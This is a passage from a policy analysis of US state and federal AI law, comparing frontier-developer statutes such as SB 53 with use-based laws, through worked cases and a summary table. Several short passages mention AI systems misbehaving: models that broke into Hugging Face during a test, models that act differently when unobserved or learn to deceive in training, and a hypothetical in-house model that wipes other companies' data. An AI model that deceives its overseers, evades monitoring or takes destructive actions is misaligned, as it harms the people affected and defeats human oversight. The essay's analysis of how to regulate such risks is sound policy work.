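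The patchwork argument is a weak justification for the federal bills, however. The three frontier statutes share most of their definitions and duties and differ mainly in deadlines, audits and whistleblower rules. Use-based laws differ much more. Human review can exempt a hiring program from California's rules but not necessarily from Colorado's, and Texas requires proof of intent. Both federal proposals would preempt the frontier statutes, which are already nearly uniform, and leave most use-based laws in place. The patchwork argument will be stronger if California passes SB 27 and other states adopt different limits.

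The federal government's greater capacity is a better reason for national rules. Bullock argues that Illinois cannot run a demanding audit system for technology companies in other states. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete by being lenient unless a regulator sets detailed standards. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, up from the current $15 million. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for published frameworks, which California cannot do under SB 53.

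Without a federal frontier AI law, officials have improvised. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. A federal law could set out when officials may restrict access to a model and how a company can appeal, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency orders.

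The case for state action is largely that states have passed laws and Congress hasn't. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed preemption in November 2025. The federal sponsors took some of their draft almost word for word from SB 53, which they could not have done if the moratorium had stopped California from passing it. Bullock, who wants a federal framework, still thought the June draft would do more harm than good, because it would block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. If Congress then failed to update its own rules, a 2026 law could end up governing much more capable models.

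Congress could reduce this risk by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as it does in many environmental laws. Developers would still face different rules in different states, but the federal government could build expertise without stopping California or New York from responding to a new danger.

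## Whether use-based law can deal with catastrophic risk

If Congress left states with little more than their laws on how AI is used, the amount of protection the public lost would depend on whether those laws can address catastrophic risk.

### The case for regulating only uses

Supporters of use-based law argue that a model causes harm only when someone uses it, as when a hospital relies on it for a bad diagnosis or a criminal has it write an attack. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. A large model that only summarized meeting notes would have needed the same kind of safety protocol as one that helped run a power grid.

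A related argument is that a general-purpose model is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing. A phishing email can mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open an attachment, just as an ordinary email might. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never has to show it to the model. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to rely mostly on defences at the point where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work.

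A developer's own tests can also mislead. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay by the same two writers, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors suspected.

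The last part of the case is that a rule delaying a model by three months delays the cancer researcher as well as the attacker. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could curtail useful innovation, and had said earlier that month that it could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

Neither Newsom nor Narayanan and Kapoor go so far as to say that the law should regulate the hospitals and banks that use AI, punish criminals who misuse it, and leave developers alone. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also objected that the bill covered too little, because small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes much lighter duties but also bases them on training compute rather than on where people use the model. Narayanan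 and Kapoor mean their argument mainly for deliberate misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

### What rules on use miss

Some harm can happen before a model has any outside users. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A use-based law could count testing as a "use", but its duties would then fall on the developer, making it in effect a frontier statute.

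Rules on use also work best on people and organizations with something to lose. A hospital, for example, has a reputation and assets to protect and lawyers to advise it. But making or trying to make a biological weapon is already a federal crime punishable by up to life in prison, and a person willing to risk that will not worry about a state AI law. A filter on the developer's servers, by contrast, affects all customers, including those who would ignore the law.

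There are also dangers that only the developer can find. A supermarket can check whether its hiring program picks good managers, but it cannot realistically test whether the underlying model behaves differently when it is not being watched. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may acquire a tendency to deceive during training, before any customer sees it. They add that if an AI system might blackmail or defraud its own user, it makes little sense to make that user responsible for preventing it.

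Narayanan and Kapoor's point about biology shows that a filter has a downside, but not that it is useless. Suppose 10 million people ask a model about biology and ten of them are planning a weapon. A filter that stops nine of the ten, and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else, inconveniences about 100,000 innocent people. That would clearly not be worth it to stop nine phishing emails, but it might be well worth it to stop nine attempts at a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar downside elsewhere, since they think it worthwhile for developers to refuse to generate any nudes because a model cannot tell whether the person pictured consented. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a short reply to them, Cullen (2024) seems right to argue that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

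Defences outside the model need advance warning, too. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS. Software makers can fix such flaws in time only if they learn that a model can find them before attackers have that ability, and the model's developer is usually the first to know.

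However, the developer may prefer not to know what its model can do. If it finds that the model is good at hacking and can't prevent this, it has to admit that it is releasing a hacking tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the testing. This is a good argument for independent testers, but they would still need access to the model before its release, and no rule on users gives them that access.

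### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both model-based and use-based laws for frontier risks. They argue that a law about models would not cover some risks even if engineers could count training compute perfectly, because some dangerous conduct by a developer is not a feature of any model. A developer might hire a saboteur, quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop dangerous releases, or let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret and build powerful models with it. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a very capable agent lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weak model has it.

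Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based law partly because legislators cannot foresee the uses of a general technology, and partly because it can be more burdensome than rules on developers. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from before TRAIGA, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for software that affected decisions about jobs, loans and the like. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such paperwork moves choices about AI to senior management, when the economic benefit of a new technology comes largely from many people trying it in their own work. HB 1709 is an extreme example, though. TRAIGA, the law Texas passed, requires almost nothing of an honest business, so the burden depends more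 on how legislators write a use-based law than on the approach itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have regulators supervise the leading companies, as they do banks. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine already on sale doesn't usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. They watch the bank itself because a failure in its processes can make a sound product risky overnight. The comparison with banks suits a model on the developer's servers, which the developer can change at any time, but it suits an open model badly because the developer loses control of every downloaded copy.

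Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The company might have to report on dangerous abilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys, both at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision likely to increase the risk. Nobody would then have to decide whether a small change had produced a "new" model.

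A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing $1.5 billion of research among five subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law can already treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. The frontier statutes similarly count the revenue of affiliates.

They have less to say about dangerous abilities that spread to developers far behind the frontier. They think the leading firms would still need special supervision, but concede they do not have "any very good answer" for everyone else. If efficiency keeps improving as fast as the estimates described earlier suggest, this is a serious, near-term limitation.

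### Five cases

**A user seeks help with a biological weapon.** The frontier statutes put duties on the large developer before any harm occurs. Its framework must address models that could give expert help with such weapons, and its transparency report must summarize its tests for this risk. Use-based laws add almost nothing, because Colorado's act does not apply when nobody is deciding on a job or a loan, and Texas's ban covers only a developer or deployer that intended to encourage crime.

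If the developer's staff notice three weeks of alarming questions and close the account, none of the three frontier statutes requires them to tell the police or the state, because an attempt that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident. The user can immediately open an account with a competitor.

**A model causes damage inside its developer's company.** Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to manage its computers, and the model wipes $300 million worth of other companies' data. Before the damage, SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of the risk from that use. Afterwards, because nobody was hurt and the loss is below $1 billion, the developer has to report the damage only if the model also deceived it in the way SB 53 specifies. The owners of the data can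 sue.

Colorado's act would apply only if the company used the model on people such as its own job applicants. Other rules on use can matter in-house, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept for a developer that uses its model to trade on financial markets. State oversight may also be weaker when the in-house work is for the federal government. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with the developer.

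**A hiring tool built on a large model is biased.** The frontier statutes do not apply, even if the tool unfairly rejects 100,000 people, because losing a job opportunity is not death, injury or property damage. From January, Colorado's act will require the employer to give notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards, and the software firm to supply documents. New York City requires a bias audit before use if the employer relies heavily enough on the tool. Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination. Older discrimination law applies everywhere, usually after the harm has occurred.

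**A companion chatbot encourages self-harm.** California's SB 243 and, from January, Colorado's HB 26-1263 require operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, whether or not anyone has been hurt. California's law also lets an injured person sue. The frontier statutes are of little use here, because one death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe and encouraging suicide is not among the crimes they list. If the chatbot runs on a frontier model and ignored its developer's safety instructions, a lawyer could argue that this was a "loss of control", which is reportable after a single death. The acts do not define the term, but this reading would count many ordinary failures as losses of control.

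In Illinois, Representative Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have addressed chatbots and catastrophic risk together. It would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. SB 315, which Illinois enacted, covers only frontier developers.

**A dangerous open model could come from a small or foreign developer.** The frontier statutes impose few or no duties on small developers, and the main penalties do not apply to them.

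In principle, the New York act covers a large foreign developer, since a copy of its model running on a server in Buffalo would be enough to meet the act's requirement of a link to the state. MultiState notes that California's act has no such requirement. But New York would struggle to collect a $1 million penalty from a company with no American assets, and no court can recall downloaded copies. Use-based laws do better in one respect, because a Colorado employer that ranks applicants with a foreign open model has the same duties as one that uses an American model. However, use-based laws don't stop someone who uses a foreign model to carry out an attack.

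New York's original act also covered distilled models, but MultiState reports that the final version leaves them out. The omission has limited effect on small developers, because a start-up that distilled a dangerous model for $6 million would have fallen far short of the $100 million spending test in the New York State Senate's first print.

| Case | Law that applies | Who has duties | Before the harm | After the harm |
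|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Frontier statutes; criminal law | Large developer; the user | Framework, summaries of tests | Incident report if the harm is catastrophic; prosecution |
| Damage from in-house use | Frontier statutes; negligence law | Large developer | Framework, confidential summaries | Incident report in a few circumstances; lawsuits |
| Biased hiring tool | Colorado and New York City laws; Texas if intentional; discrimination law | Employer; in Colorado also the software firm | Notice, bias audit | Explanation, correction, human review; lawsuits |
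| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | California and Colorado chatbot laws; Texas if intentional | Operator | Suicide protocol | State penalties; lawsuits in California |
| Open model from a small developer | Use-based laws for covered uses; criminal law | Whoever uses the model | Only the duties tied to that use | Same, or prosecution |
| Open model from a large foreign developer | Frontier statutes, hard to enforce; use-based laws; criminal law | Developer; whoever uses the model | Framework and reports on paper | Penalties on paper; prosecution of users |

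### Gaps that neither kind of law fills

Open models are the largest gap. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. Monitoring is easier than building refusals into a model, because an analyst can judge hundreds of questions from one account together. The frontier statutes place their duties on the developer, so they do not require a cloud company that rents out somebody else's open model to watch for a user who asks about pathogens for three weeks. A rule for hosts would reach most users, but not an attacker who runs a copy on private machines.

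European law partly addresses the problem of small models. According to CSIS, the EU can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, whereas the American state laws rely on fixed thresholds. An American state could give an agency the same power. But the designation of an open model would often come after its release, and would then be useful mainly if it placed duties on hosts.

Only defences in the physical world remain against an attacker with a private copy of a model. Obtaining materials is one of the hard steps in making a biological weapon, so a state could require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. None of the AI laws in the table requires this. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They are wary of restricting who may possess a powerful model, because this would threaten personal liberty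 and might not work without other countries' cooperation. The case for looking beyond the model is most persuasive here, since checks by DNA sellers work no matter who trained the model or where.

Use-based law can also miss a bias that many employers share, because each employer may have too little data to detect it. Suppose a program passes 50% of men and 40% of women, and an employer uses it on 50 of each. About 25 men and 20 women would pass, but even if the program were fair, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. If 500 such employers pooled their results, about 12,500 of 25,000 men and 10,000 of 25,000 women would have passed, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The software firm may be able to pool these results, and the company that trained the underlying model might see the same pattern across several firms' products. Colorado requires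 the software firm to disclose limitations it knows about but does not require it to look for them. New York City's audits can pool several employers' data but cover only tools used in the city.

Both kinds of law also fail to address the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems described earlier, even if each decision comes with the notice and human reviewer that Colorado requires.

### How far the frontier statutes already regulate companies

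The enacted laws distinguish less sharply between regulating models and regulating companies than the arguments about them do. After the SB 1047 veto, legislators moved towards regulating companies. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) found that bills from summer 2025 in California, New York and Michigan all based coverage on the developer as a whole. Michigan's bill would have covered developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training AI models and at least $5 million on one of them. SB 53, as drafted at the time, would have let the attorney general replace the computing threshold with another measure, such as company size or test scores. The enacted version dropped that power but added the revenue test.

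The trigger therefore has two parts, training compute for the model and revenue for the company. Some of the duties also concern the model and others the company. A transparency report covers one model and is due when that model is released. Summaries of internal risk are normally due every three months, whether or not anything has changed, which is close to the periodic disclosure that Ball and Ramakrishnan want. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements about the company and its owners, and the Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls.

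The framework falls somewhere in between. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes it as "enterprise-wide", which is true in that it covers internal governance and security. But the act requires it to apply only to the company's frontier models, so most of the company's products can be outside it. The New York State Senate asks for slightly more than California here, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, not just how it "approaches" it.

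Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are a fair test of how far the statutes regulate companies. A large developer that secretly abolished its release committee would probably break the law, because its framework must describe its internal governance and the developer must follow the framework it publishes. The statutes also cover the pair of models that are dangerous only in combination, provided the capable one is a frontier model and contributes materially to the risk. They protect only partly against a saboteur, because the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders but need not cover every other system a saboteur could damage.

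The three statutes mostly do not cover the theft of an algorithm. Their security provisions cover model weights but do not mention the methods used to produce them, and the theft of a method is not a critical safety incident. Someone who stole a method might be able to train better models than the one they would get by stealing weights.

Twelve weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan described a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties as a possible "sensible, intermediate step". They warned that such a law would keep some drawbacks of a model-based trigger. One that SB 53 keeps is the need to decide when a changed model requires a new transparency report, which the law leaves to large developers' own frameworks.
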